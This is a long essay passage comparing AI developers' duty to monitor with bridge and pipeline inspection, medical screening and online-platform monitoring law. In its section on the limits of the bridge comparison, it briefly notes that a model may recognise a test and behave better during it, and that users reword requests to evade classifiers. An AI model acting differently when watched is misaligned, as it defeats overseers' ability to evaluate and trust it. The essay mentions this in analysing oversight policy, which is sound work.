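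The failed test then became a reason not to test again. In 2011, after inspectors found extensive cracking in a similar bridge at Louisville, the FHWA advised states to check welds in this type of steel "unless this verification has been previously conducted". The Memphis bridge had been tested in 1982, so ARDOT did not order another test. An exemption for work already done is sensible only if somebody checks how well it was done. A developer that tested a model for some danger two years ago, with a method it now knows to be poor, shouldn't treat the matter as settled.

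After the near-disaster, the FHWA replaced its advice with an order. Kalla (2021), in *Non-Destructive Testing of Fracture Critical Members*, gave the states directions for testing these welds. According to FHWA (2023), states had to identify the bridges at risk and add tests such as ultrasound to the hands-on inspections. The order also warned that a state that ignored it might be liable if a bridge failed. Ultrasonic testing had already been used on this bridge nearly forty years earlier. The duty grew because the authorities had learned what the older inspections were missing.

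The Memphis crack also casts some doubt on the reasoning behind longer inspection intervals. The FHWA justified them partly by observing that bridges usually deteriorate in a controlled and stable way. But Santosuosso and colleagues found that this crack grew in sudden jumps. The first left a thin layer of steel on the outside, so nobody could have seen the crack from there. The second broke the surface, and the third cut through the rest of the side plate. When damage develops like this, a good rating last year is weaker evidence that the bridge is sound this year.

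### Pipelines and the devices that travel inside them

Gas companies bury their pipelines, so passers-by can't see a crack in one. An operator can dig up a section, fill the line with water at high pressure to see whether it holds, or send an inspection device called a "pig" through it. The flow of gas usually pushes the pig along while it measures the pipe wall. One common type magnetises the steel and detects the magnetic field that leaks out where corrosion has thinned the wall. Analysts then decide which readings justify digging. A standard pig that magnetises the pipe along its length is good at finding corrosion but can miss a narrow crack running in the same direction, so the operator needs a different device to find such cracks.

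The device also has to fit through the pipe, and older lines may have tight bends, narrow valves or changes in diameter that would stop it. On 9 September 2010, one such line, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, exploded under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The NTSB traced the rupture to a bad lengthwise weld in a section the company had installed in 1956. The flaw was visible when the section was installed. The company's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, and it later checked for external corrosion using methods that could not have revealed a bad seam. Regulators had also exempted older lines from a pressure test that, in the NTSB's view, would probably have exposed the defect.

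In 2019 the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, issued rules requiring operators to re-establish the safe pressure of many older lines that lacked proper records or had been exempt from pressure testing. Operators also had to assess more lines outside the most sensitive areas, but in some moderately populated places this second duty covers a line only if an inspection device can pass through it. This writes "ought implies can" into regulation, with the awkward result that an operator with an old, obstructed line is exempt from a duty that one with a better line has to meet.

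A different rule removes most of that advantage for new construction. 49 CFR 192.150, which dates from 1994, requires operators to design and build new gas transmission lines, and replacement parts for old ones, so that internal inspection devices can pass through them. Exceptions include pipe sizes for which nobody sells a suitable device. After San Bruno, the NTSB recommended altering every transmission line to accept the devices, starting with the older ones, but section 192.150 itself does not require operators to rebuild old lines.

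### The duty to build something that can be inspected

A builder may owe the public a structure that its owner can inspect, even before anyone has a duty to inspect it. Otherwise a company could escape any duty to inspect by building things that nobody can examine. Section 192.150 imposes this duty to build for inspection on gas companies. The duty is easiest to defend when the builder can foresee that someone will need to look, and when making room for inspection costs far less at the start. A wide bend adds little to the price of a pipeline while the trench is open, but replacing a tight bend later means digging up a street.

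The exception for unusual pipe sizes sets a sensible limit, since the operator must leave room for existing instruments but need not invent new ones. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to record an agent's commands in a form investigators can search, give each agent its own account so that its actions are traceable, and leave its written reasoning readable where possible. The developer would not have to delay every model until researchers can fully explain its internal activations.

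Where inspection is impossible, designers may be able to limit the harm from a failure instead. The Silver Bridge's designers could have used more bars in each link, so that one broken bar would not have brought down the bridge. The 2022 bridge rule drops hands-on inspection for members with proven redundancy. Similarly, a developer that can't reliably tell what an agent intends can still deny it access to the internet and to passwords. If the restrictions hold, the developer owes less monitoring of the agent, but it has to check the restrictions.

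### How far the comparison with AI holds

Highway agencies and AI developers both keep control of what they have put into use. The Arkansas highway department had a duty to inspect the bridge even though it did not make the bad weld, because it was responsible for inspections and thousands of drivers a day relied on the department and could not examine the girders themselves. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has at least as strong a duty, since it also built the model. It can usually restrict the model faster than a state can close a bridge, unless it has given up control by publishing the weights.

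Hidden deterioration also has a counterpart in AI systems. A model's parameters do not deteriorate, but its use changes as people discover new ways around its refusals or a deployer connects it to a payment system. Bridge owners must recalculate how much weight a bridge can carry when its condition or its loads change. Letting a chatbot run programs is similar to increasing the load on a bridge, because tests of the old chatbot are no longer good evidence that the new arrangement is safe.

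The comparison is weakest on privacy, as it was with the tugs' radios. An ultrasonic probe collects no information about the drivers crossing a bridge, and a device inside a gas line collects none about the households it supplies. Bridge owners can therefore decide how often to inspect by weighing money, inconvenience and danger, while an AI developer also has to weigh its users' loss of privacy.

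Unlike steel, AI models and their users can also react to inspection. A user who works out which words trigger a classifier can choose other words, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The FHWA could publish its rating scale and let state engineers argue over each threshold without making cracks harder to find, but a developer can't be so open about its thresholds. It also can't rely on a fixed inspection interval like 24 months, because a trick that defeats its safeguards can spread among users in a day.

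Finally, engineers understand how steel breaks much better than anyone understands how AI models fail, though engineers' knowledge is also incomplete. The designers of 1927 did not know about the corrosion that destroyed their bridge, and ARDOT could not identify the event that made the Memphis crack spread. But engineers can calculate what load a girder will bear and test whether the structure would survive without that girder. A bridge owner can use those methods to justify inspecting less. AI developers have no equally reliable way to show that a model is low-risk, so they have a weaker case for reducing monitoring on that basis. They have a stronger case when they limit what the model can do, because outsiders can test whether an agent has no route to the internet.

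## Medical tests: when being able to detect does not create a duty to look

A patient may lose an organ after a doctor finds a harmless tumour, which is worse than the money a bridge owner loses when an inspector finds a harmless crack. Doctors have therefore had to work out when not to use a good test. Medical testing is closer to an AI developer's problem than bridge inspection is, because doctors examine people, who may not want the result.

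### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find a disease early. They have not asked for the test, as *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* points out, so it should do more good than harm. In 1968 the World Health Organization published a report by James Wilson, of the Ministry of Health in London, and Gunnar Jungner, a hospital chemist in Gothenburg. Their ten principles, which *Newborn Screening for Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases* describes as still highly relevant, are in short form:

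1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has an early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops from its early stage.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable beside other medical spending.
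10. The search for cases continues over time.

Only the fifth of Wilson and Jungner's principles requires a good test. According to *The Use of Whole Genome and Exome Sequencing for Newborn Screening*, the list went beyond the idea that a health service should screen newborns for a disease because it technically can. Screening for an untreatable disease fails the second principle, however accurate or cheap the test is. Wilson and Jungner meant others to adapt their principles to new situations, though *Screening criteria* criticizes many commentators for treating them with almost biblical reverence.

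### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but clinics began scanning the thyroid during other check-ups with ultrasound, which was cheap and improving. The rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*.

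According to *A decade of thyroidology*, Ahn and colleagues examined this rise in 2014 by comparing screening, diagnoses and deaths in existing national data. Regions that screened more people diagnosed more thyroid cancer, but the death rate stayed low and flat. They concluded that most of the new cases were overdiagnoses, meaning real cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. An overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm because the test correctly detects a cancer, so a more accurate scanner would have found even more of these cases.

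A rough calculation shows how little the extra diagnoses could have achieved. The yearly rate rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. That is 68.4 more diagnoses per 100,000. Thyroid cancer killed about 0.5 Koreans per 100,000 a year, a figure given in *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer*. Even if the extra diagnoses had prevented that many deaths, doctors would have diagnosed about 137 more people for each life saved:

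68.4 / 0.5 ≈ 137

The flat death rate suggests that they saved far fewer. Many patients had operations they did not need. Patients who have their whole thyroid removed must take hormone tablets for life, and the operation can damage the glands that control calcium in the blood or the nerves that move the vocal cords.

A flat death rate is consistent with overdiagnosis, but also with the disease becoming more common while treatment improved. The data on income make the second explanation less likely. Richer Koreans had more screening, more thyroid cancer diagnoses and more complications from surgery, while poorer Koreans had more deaths from the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers used as comparisons, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths. Wealth is unlikely to protect people from those diseases but cause thyroid cancer, so richer people probably had more diagnoses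 because they had more scans.

In the three years after 2012, the rate of diagnoses fell by about 45 per cent, to 63.5 per 100,000, and surgical complications fell too. The income study attributes the fall in diagnoses to public concern about overdiagnosis. However, *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* notes that this fall began two years before the public debate of 2014, and points to changes in medical guidelines. Experts have since advised against routine thyroid screening.

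The retreat from screening may have done harm. Deaths from thyroid cancer reached their lowest rate in 2013 and then rose until 2018, according to *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. Part of such a rise among patients may only reflect who was diagnosed, because a larger share of patients die when fewer of them have harmless cancers. But doctors may also have overlooked some dangerous cancers, and the study calls for more research on this. The excessive screening in 2012 doesn't show that doctors should have done no screening at all.

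### A set list of genes

Doctors who suspect a genetic disease can order sequencing of a patient's whole genome or just the exome, the part that codes for proteins. The laboratory then holds data on thousands of genes unrelated to the patient's complaint. A child tested for seizures may carry a DNA variant that makes sudden heart failure likely at forty.

In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) told laboratories to search for such variants in a set list of genes, whatever the reason for the test. In *ACMG Recommendations for Reporting of Incidental Findings in Clinical Exome and Genome*, Green, Berg and colleagues called the results "incidental findings" but defined them as the results of a deliberate search, so laboratories had a duty to look. They argued that doctors and laboratory staff have a duty to prevent harm by warning patients and families about serious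 conditions that medicine can often do something about. They admitted that the evidence on benefits, risks and costs was insufficient, and relied partly on clinical judgement.

Under the 2013 rule, patients could avoid these findings only by refusing sequencing. Green and colleagues thought it impractical to counsel every patient about dozens of unrelated conditions, and held that the duty to warn took priority over the patient's autonomy. *Genetic incidental findings* (Vayena and Tasioulas, 2013) reports critics' objection that this denied patients a "right not to know". The ACMG later let patients refuse the extra findings and still have the test. Its current policy, set out in *Recommendations for reporting of secondary findings in clinical exome and genome sequencing* (Miller, Lee and colleagues, 2021), calls for an informed choice when the patient consents to sequencing. In practice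 the default varies. In one study cited in that paper, 4 of 12 laboratories reported the findings only to patients who asked for them.

The list has grown from 56 genes in 2013 to 59 in 2017, 73 in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 81 in 2023. The 2025 version added three more, and *Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations* gives the current total as 84. To decide whether to add a gene, an ACMG working group considers several questions:

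- Can standard sequencing detect most of the harmful variants?
- Can further tests confirm the disease?
- Does the disease stay hidden until it does serious damage?
- Do most people with a harmful variant become ill? (Geneticists call this share the penetrance.)
- Is there a medical treatment, or a form of surveillance, that helps?

The group sets no fixed threshold for penetrance, the share of people with a variant who develop the disease. Laboratories report a variant only if they are at least about 90 per cent confident that it causes disease.

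The genes left off the list show how these criteria work. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings in clinical exome* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) explains why the group again left out RUNX1, a gene linked to blood cancer. In one study, 62 per cent of affected families had such a cancer, but researchers had found those families because somebody was already ill, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for people whose variant is found by chance. There was also little evidence that regular blood tests would help them. The group postponed a decision on ADA2, a gene linked to strokes, although an effective treatment exists. Everyone with two harmful copies would have to take the treatment for life, and nobody knew how many would have stayed well without it.

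A laboratory can also hold the data for every listed gene and have no duty to examine it. Some laboratories sequence a whole exome but analyse only the few genes a doctor has asked about. Miller and colleagues do not expect them to search the rest, partly because doctors document consent less reliably for these narrower tests and the searches could multiply the laboratories' work without extra payment. So the ACMG bases the duty to look on the kind of test the patient agreed to, even when the laboratory is equally able to look.

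Elsewhere, the European Society of Human Genetics and the Canadian College of Medical Geneticists oppose routine searches, while a French medical society and Genomics England support them with their own lists, according to *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*. All of them can use the same sequencing technology, so their disagreement is about what patients gain from a search and what they have agreed to. *Measuring disease likelihood in genomic ascertainment*, published in 2026, describes much of the list's clinical effect as unknown more than a decade after its introduction, and warns that some variants now classed as harmful are benign.

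### When a result changes years later

Laboratories often find a genetic variant whose effect nobody knows. They report it as a variant of uncertain significance, and years later research may show that it is dangerous or harmless. By then the patient may have gone without treatment, or had surgery because doctors wrongly thought the variant was dangerous.

According to European guidelines from 2015, quoted in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*, laboratories are not expected to reanalyse old data systematically. But if a laboratory or the experts on a disease decide to reclassify a variant, the laboratory must find the patients who may be affected, issue new reports and contact the doctors who referred them. So the laboratory must act once it knows that a result is out of date, but it has no general duty to look for outdated results.

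The ACMG asks laboratories to set policies for re-evaluating variants, respond to requests, and report changes that could affect a patient's care. It also treats recontact as a shared responsibility that includes the clinician who ordered the test, according to the 2025 review *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*. The review finds the professional guidance unclear and inconsistent about who must do what.

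American law requires little more. Doctors must try to reach former patients when they discover, or should have discovered, that their original advice was wrong. If the advice was sound when given, courts have recognised a duty to recontact in only two limited circumstances, according to *From Genetics to Genomics*. One is when a doctor has given a treatment that requires an established follow-up.

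A lawsuit in South Carolina came close to testing the duty. In 2007 Athena Diagnostics, which Quest Diagnostics now owns, found a variant in the SCN1A gene of Christian Millare, a small boy with seizures. Harmful variants in this gene indicate Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. Doctors should not give carbamazepine, the drug he was taking, to children with that syndrome. Athena classed the variant as uncertain, he stayed on the drug, and he died about six months later. Athena reclassified the variant as harmful in 2009, but his mother, Amy Williams, learned of the original result only in 2014. She sued in 2016, and Quest and Athena replied that the time limit had passed, as Genome Web reported in *Plaintiffs Argue Against Quest, Athena’s Motion To Dismiss Negligence Case* (2016).

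The laboratory won in 2020. *What A Mess* (2020), an article on the genetic counselling blog The DNA Exchange, explains that the judge relied on the time limit and on the difficulty of proving that the classification caused the death. She also found that no reasonable jury could call the original classification an error. The article notes that earlier case reports, one partly by Athena's own staff, had suggested that the variant was harmful, but that most specialists who commented defended the 2007 classification. The ruling did not settle whether the laboratory had to tell anyone about the change in 2009, which came too late to help the boy.

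Better detection would not have helped him either. The laboratory had found the variant, but the doctors treating him never received its report, and the doctor who had ordered the test could not remember seeing it. In the formula for harm prevented, d × i × v, detection had succeeded, but intervention was zero because no warning reached the right doctor.

The main argument against a wider duty to recontact is that it would take too much staff time. If a laboratory has tested 100,000 people and a yearly review takes one hour per person, it would need about 60 full-time staff for the reviews. Searching its database for one reclassified variant might take a few minutes and produce 30 names. The European rule requires only this kind of database search. Automatic reanalysis may eventually make yearly reviews quick as well, which would strengthen the case for a wider duty, but somebody would still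 have to check the results and find people who have moved or changed doctors.

Somebody also has to be responsible for follow-up. *Variants of uncertain significance in BRCA* asks whether that should be the laboratory, the clinician, the genetic counsellor or the patient, who could be expected to check back periodically. In a comment under The DNA Exchange's article, Williams asked whether a parent already managing a disabled child's appointments should have to call the laboratory monthly, quarterly or annually. Her objection seems right, because the laboratory knows when it has changed a classification, and a parent would have to keep calling to find out.

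### Screening conversations

Wilson and Jungner's principles reduce to five conditions for a program that monitors conversations. The harm must be serious and well understood, the signal reliable, the response useful, the checking acceptable to users, and the cost reasonable. One such program might look for requests to write fake bank messages that steal passwords, and another for users who may be developing a gambling problem.

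| Test | Fake bank messages | Gambling problems |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | Yes; the fraud works in a familiar way | Serious, but it is unclear which users will come to harm |
| Reliable signal | Fairly; some requests come from security trainers | Weak; sports fans ask similar questions |
| Useful response | The model can refuse at once | The model can suggest help, but staff can do little more |
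| Acceptability | Most users would probably accept an automatic check | Many would object to a record of their suspected addiction |
| Cost | Low, if staff read only disputed cases | High, if staff have to assess each user |

The fraud program passes and the gambling program probably fails, even if a developer could build both in an afternoon. The model could still respond sensibly to a user who mentions gambling debts, because that does not require the developer to search everyone's conversations for signs of addiction.

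The comparison with screening is strongest where a developer checks very large numbers of people for something rare. Better classifiers reduce false alarms but do not solve overdiagnosis. Suppose 1,000 users write that they want to hurt a former employer, and all mean it at the time, but only five would ever do anything. A perfect detector of angry intentions flags all 1,000. If the developer reports them all to the police, 995 people get a visit over something they would never have done, yet every flag still counts as correct in the developer's statistics.

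To judge monitoring, developers need to know whether it reduces harm. The number of accounts they flag or close doesn't show this, just as the number of cancers Korean doctors found didn't show whether screening helped patients. Ahn and colleagues compared regions with different amounts of screening. A developer could do something similar by introducing a new classifier in some countries before others and comparing the rates of reported fraud. This is much harder for rare violence, because even a large company may see too few cases to measure any effect.

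The ACMG's list is a good model for handling data that a developer already holds. A developer could publish the harms it searches for, its reason for including each, and its process for adding or removing them, while keeping its detection thresholds secret. The European rule on recontact would also work well for AI developers. If a developer decided that a pattern it used to dismiss was dangerous, it would search its old records for that pattern and tell the businesses using its model.

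### Where a developer differs from a doctor

A doctor can explain a test to one patient and ask for consent, but a developer has millions of users, and most of them accept its terms without reading them. That is much weaker consent to being examined. Green and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they decided that proper counselling was impractical, and their peers still made them restore the patient's choice. A developer could likewise let adults refuse checks for harms that fall only on themselves. It can't sensibly offer the same choice for fraud, because people committing fraud would refuse the checks.

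Screening is also meant to benefit the person tested, though genetic findings may help relatives too. Monitoring AI systems often burdens the user to protect someone else. Medicine has a separate rule for some conflicts of this kind, the duty of therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, and the screening criteria cannot replace it.

The biggest difference is that doctors did not make the diseases they look for. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines is more like a doctor whose treatment needs a follow-up, or a manufacturer that must watch for faults in its medical devices. Under Wilson and Jungner's second principle, a health service need not look for a disease it can't treat. A developer can rarely use that excuse for harm done by a model it still controls, because it can correct, restrict or withdraw the model.

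A developer may also be able to look less intrusively than a doctor can. A doctor has to identify a patient with a dangerous gene in order to help them, but a developer can often find a recurring fault through aggregate monitoring. One correction then protects all the developer's users, including those who would have refused to be examined.

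## Online platforms: why the law refuses a general duty to monitor

Legislators have made a single decision about most of the searches an online platform could run, whereas doctors weigh each screening test separately. Large email companies and social networks can check almost every unencrypted file and message on their servers, but neither the European Union nor the United States has made that a general duty. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that the duty to monitor widens as the ability to monitor grows, because scanning has improved enormously and legislators have kept refusing to require it.

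### Article 8 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, bars any "general obligation to monitor" what providers transmit or store, and any general duty to look for signs of illegal activity. General monitoring means watching everything all users do, rather than checking for a specific known item or person. In 2000, when few companies could have scanned everything, an EU directive set much the same rule. Legislators kept it in 2022, even though the largest companies could by then scan everything.

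Article 8 limits what governments and courts may demand of platforms. Platforms can still investigate on their own initiative, and under the Act those that investigate in good faith do not lose their exemption from liability merely for doing so. The Act also allows other ways to make a platform deal with illegal material.

Anyone can notify a platform about a particular item. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the platform counts as knowing about the item and may be liable if it doesn't act promptly. Courts and authorities can also order a platform to end or prevent a specific infringement. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed an Austrian court to order Facebook to remove copies and near-identical versions of a post that defamed a politician, provided that Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. Such an order requires Facebook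 to search many people's posts, but only for versions of one known post.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, at least once a year, how their services contribute to dangers such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce those dangers. This requires them to look for problems, but they can do much of it through aggregate monitoring. The duty depends on a platform's size rather than the quality of its scanning tools. That fits Jonas's argument, in which responsibility grows with the power to affect the world, better than it fits the widening claim.

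### A duty to report without a duty to search

American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse offences they know about, but not to look for them. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, set out in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence must report it as soon as reasonably possible. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that makes it available to the police. A provider that learns only that an offence may be planned or imminent can choose whether to report it. Under subsection (f), providers need not monitor any user or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences.

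Congress chose those last words in 2018. The earlier text said only that providers did not have to "seek" such facts, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. By 2018, large platforms had been comparing uploads with lists of known abuse images for years, and Congress named the technique to make clear that no provider had to use it.

In 2024 Congress strengthened the duty to report but left subsection (f) unchanged. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and required providers to preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

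A company that never searches for abuse images will rarely have any to report, so it can comply with the law while they circulate on its servers. The reporting system depends on companies that search by choice. The EPP Group's *immediate child protection online is essential but epp continues fighting*, a statement by the largest party group in the European Parliament, claims that voluntary searches have produced up to 99 per cent of reports of abuse material.

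### Privacy, free expression and false alarms

Legislators have good reasons for accepting that gap. One is that a duty to search everyone intrudes on people nobody suspects. In 2022, the EU's data protection bodies warned that general access to the content of communications might violate the essence of the right to privacy, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Chat Control*. More than 600 scientists made a similar objection in an open letter of December 2026. They compared scanning messages before encryption to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes, as quoted in TechRadar's *Chat Control*.

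The comparison is fair for a program that interprets private conversations, but less so for one that only checks whether a photograph is on a list of known abuse images, since the check reveals almost nothing about anybody's other photographs. But whoever controls the list can add to it, and a government could use the same program to find political leaflets.

Protecting free expression is a separate reason to refuse a general duty to monitor. A platform that is liable for every illegal post it misses will delete many lawful ones, because it usually loses very little by deleting a post wrongly. This argument is strong against penalties for missed posts, but weaker against a duty to search that leads only to confidential review.

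Errors are the most practical objection. According to the scientists' letter, nobody can currently search for new abuse images or for grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for abuse) with error rates "below a few percent". If a service carries a billion messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, it produces 20 million false alarms a day. If one reviewer can check 1,000 a day, the service needs 20,000 reviewers working every day. The scientists also argue that matching known images is less accurate than companies claim and easy to evade.

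Child-protection groups disagree. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, has dismissed such objections as "misconceptions" about how detection works, as TechRadar reports. His colleague Hannah Swirsky argued that the problem is too large for searches limited to individual suspects. The case for scanning is much stronger for known images than for grooming, because a reviewer can confirm an image match in seconds but may be unable to tell whether an affectionate message to a child came from an uncle or a predator.

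Better technology would weaken only the objection about errors. Even a perfect filter would examine the messages of people whom nobody suspects, and whoever controlled it could still choose what it searched for. If errors were the only objection, the widening claim would be right about platforms, because each improvement in filtering would bring a duty to scan closer.

### When a company becomes an agent of the state

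The United States also has a constitutional reason not to require monitoring. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which normally needs a warrant to read private messages. It does not restrict a private company acting on its own. If Congress compelled providers to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could ask judges to exclude the evidence because nobody had obtained a warrant. If judges agreed, some offenders could escape conviction.

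In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted evidence from Google's image matching because Google had chosen to search. The next year, in *United States v. Wilson*, another appeals court held that even after a voluntary search by Google, the police needed a warrant to open images that its software had flagged but no Google employee had looked at.

The state-agent problem would not defeat every monitoring law. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railways under federal rules as government searches, but allowed them without warrants because they were meant to prevent accidents, not to prosecute crews. By that reasoning, a law that made AI developers check for dangerous replies and correct their models would be more likely to survive a Fourth Amendment challenge than one that made them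 collect evidence for the police. The problem also concerns only what a government may compel, so a company that could easily find abuse images on its servers can't use the Fourth Amendment as a moral excuse for ignoring them.

### The penalty for moderating

Even voluntary monitoring can be risky if courts hold it against the company, as two early New York lawsuits showed. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the publisher of an online newsletter sued CompuServe over insulting claims in a rival newsletter that the online service carried. CompuServe had not reviewed the rival newsletter before it appeared. A federal judge ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a bookshop, which is not liable for a defamatory book unless it knows or has reason to know what the book contains.

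Prodigy, a competitor, tried to run a service suitable for families. It published content rules, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people to supervise its discussion boards. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. Prodigy said that it could not review by hand some 60,000 messages a day, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a state judge held that its efforts at control made it a publisher, responsible for what users wrote. (The president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

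Together the two rulings gave companies a reason not to monitor what their users posted. Because Prodigy had moderated some messages, the court treated it as though it could have moderated them all, which was an especially poor inference from "can" to "ought".

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The law ended the penalty for moderating but also protected companies that did nothing, though Congress could have protected only those that made a reasonable effort. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection applied even after a victim had told the company about a defamatory post. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so providers still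 have to report abuse images they know about.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), its main decision on failure to police users, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the platforms without relying on Section 230. An Islamic State gunman had killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017, and his relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and had done too little to remove it. The law holds people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to an attack, and the justices held that the companies had at most failed to stop some of their users. Such a failure creates liability only where there is a separate duty to act, and the family had not identified one.

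The family had alleged that the companies were able to prevent the harm, but had not established that they had a standing duty to do so, which is premise 1 of the repaired argument. The decision offers AI developers limited reassurance because it concerned help to terrorists rather than ordinary carelessness, and the companies had only carried and recommended what other people wrote.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

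In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. Software on the phone would convert each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing from a single match. After about 30 matches, its staff would review the matching pictures and, if they confirmed them, report the user to NCMEC.

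The threshold was meant to deal with errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent photograph in a million, and a user stores 100,000. The chance of at least one false match is about 10 per cent:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

But if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 false matches is practically zero. The errors in the yearly inspections of the Memphis bridge were not independent, and these might not be either. Within weeks, researchers had created harmless-looking pictures that had the same hash as unrelated ones, so a malicious person might in principle send somebody 30 of them. Human review was meant to catch such cases.

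Most critics worried more about what else the tool could do. Privacy groups and security researchers objected that phones would search their owners' files and that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

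In 2024 a victim of childhood abuse sued Apple in California for announcing the tool and then not using it. Her complaint is stronger than the popular argument from ability, because Apple stores the images and had presented the method as a responsible way to find them. But a company shouldn't become liable merely because it designed a tool, publicly considered the objections and changed its mind. Such liability would give companies a reason not to design these tools.

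### The European proposal in late 2026

The EU has been debating a similar question since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse online that critics call "Chat Control". The proposal would let courts or independent authorities order a service to scan messages for known abuse images, new ones and grooming. In 2023 the Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The member states, whose governments negotiate in the Council, could not agree. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping compulsory scanning orders.

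EU privacy law forbids companies from voluntarily scanning private messages unless they have an exemption. A temporary one lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. The EPP Group claimed that as many as 55,000 reports a day were lost as a result. That figure suggests how much the companies had been finding, but it doesn't measure how many children the reports protected.

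The exemption returned in July even though 311 members of the Parliament voted against it and only 228 in favour, because blocking the text at that stage took a majority of all members, roughly 360 votes. Mondaq therefore describes it as revived without the Parliament's consent, but the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that the Council accepted the Parliament's amendments. These exclude end-to-end encrypted services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*, so WhatsApp and Signal remain outside the scheme. The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028.

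Talks on the permanent law were still deadlocked at the beginning of December. The Council wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the Parliament wanted compulsory searches limited to suspects and approved by a judge. One of the Council's concerns was that companies would find less material if they could search only individual users, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Rudl (2026) reported on the same site, in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that by late November the Council was apparently considering ways around the Parliament's negotiators. A leaked proposal of 1 December would have removed the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Negotiators hoped that the round scheduled for 8 December would be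 the last.

After four years, much of the argument is about whether companies may scan everyone's messages, rather than whether they must. Better scanning tools have made the question of permission more urgent but have not produced a general duty. Britain has gone further, and since 2025 its regulator, Ofcom, has expected many high-risk services to compare publicly shared images with lists of known abuse images. This gives limited support to the claim that monitoring duties widen as capabilities grow, because it applies where errors are rarest and privacy matters least.

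### Do these rules cover chatbots?

Platform laws are designed for companies that carry content written by users, but in a chatbot conversation the developer's model generates the replies. Section 230 protects a service only for information provided by someone else, and anyone responsible for creating content "in whole or in part" counts as a provider of it.

A developer can argue that Section 230 protects a chatbot's output because the user directs the conversation, the model draws on text written by millions of other people, and search engines already show extracts from such text without losing their protection. The argument has some force when a chatbot quotes a web page or translates a user's text, but it is much weaker when the model composes new advice, because no other person wrote those sentences. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the law's two main sponsors, have said they did not intend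 it to protect such output. Their view doesn't bind courts, but it seems the better reading of the text.

Article 8 raises a similar difficulty, because the Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, which describes a saved prompt better than the model's reply. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, the Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of adding it. The Commission therefore treats a chatbot inside a very large platform as part of that platform's risks, but this does not settle the status of a standalone chatbot. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the illegal-content duties of its Online Safety Act, which had covered only some AI chatbots, to all of them.

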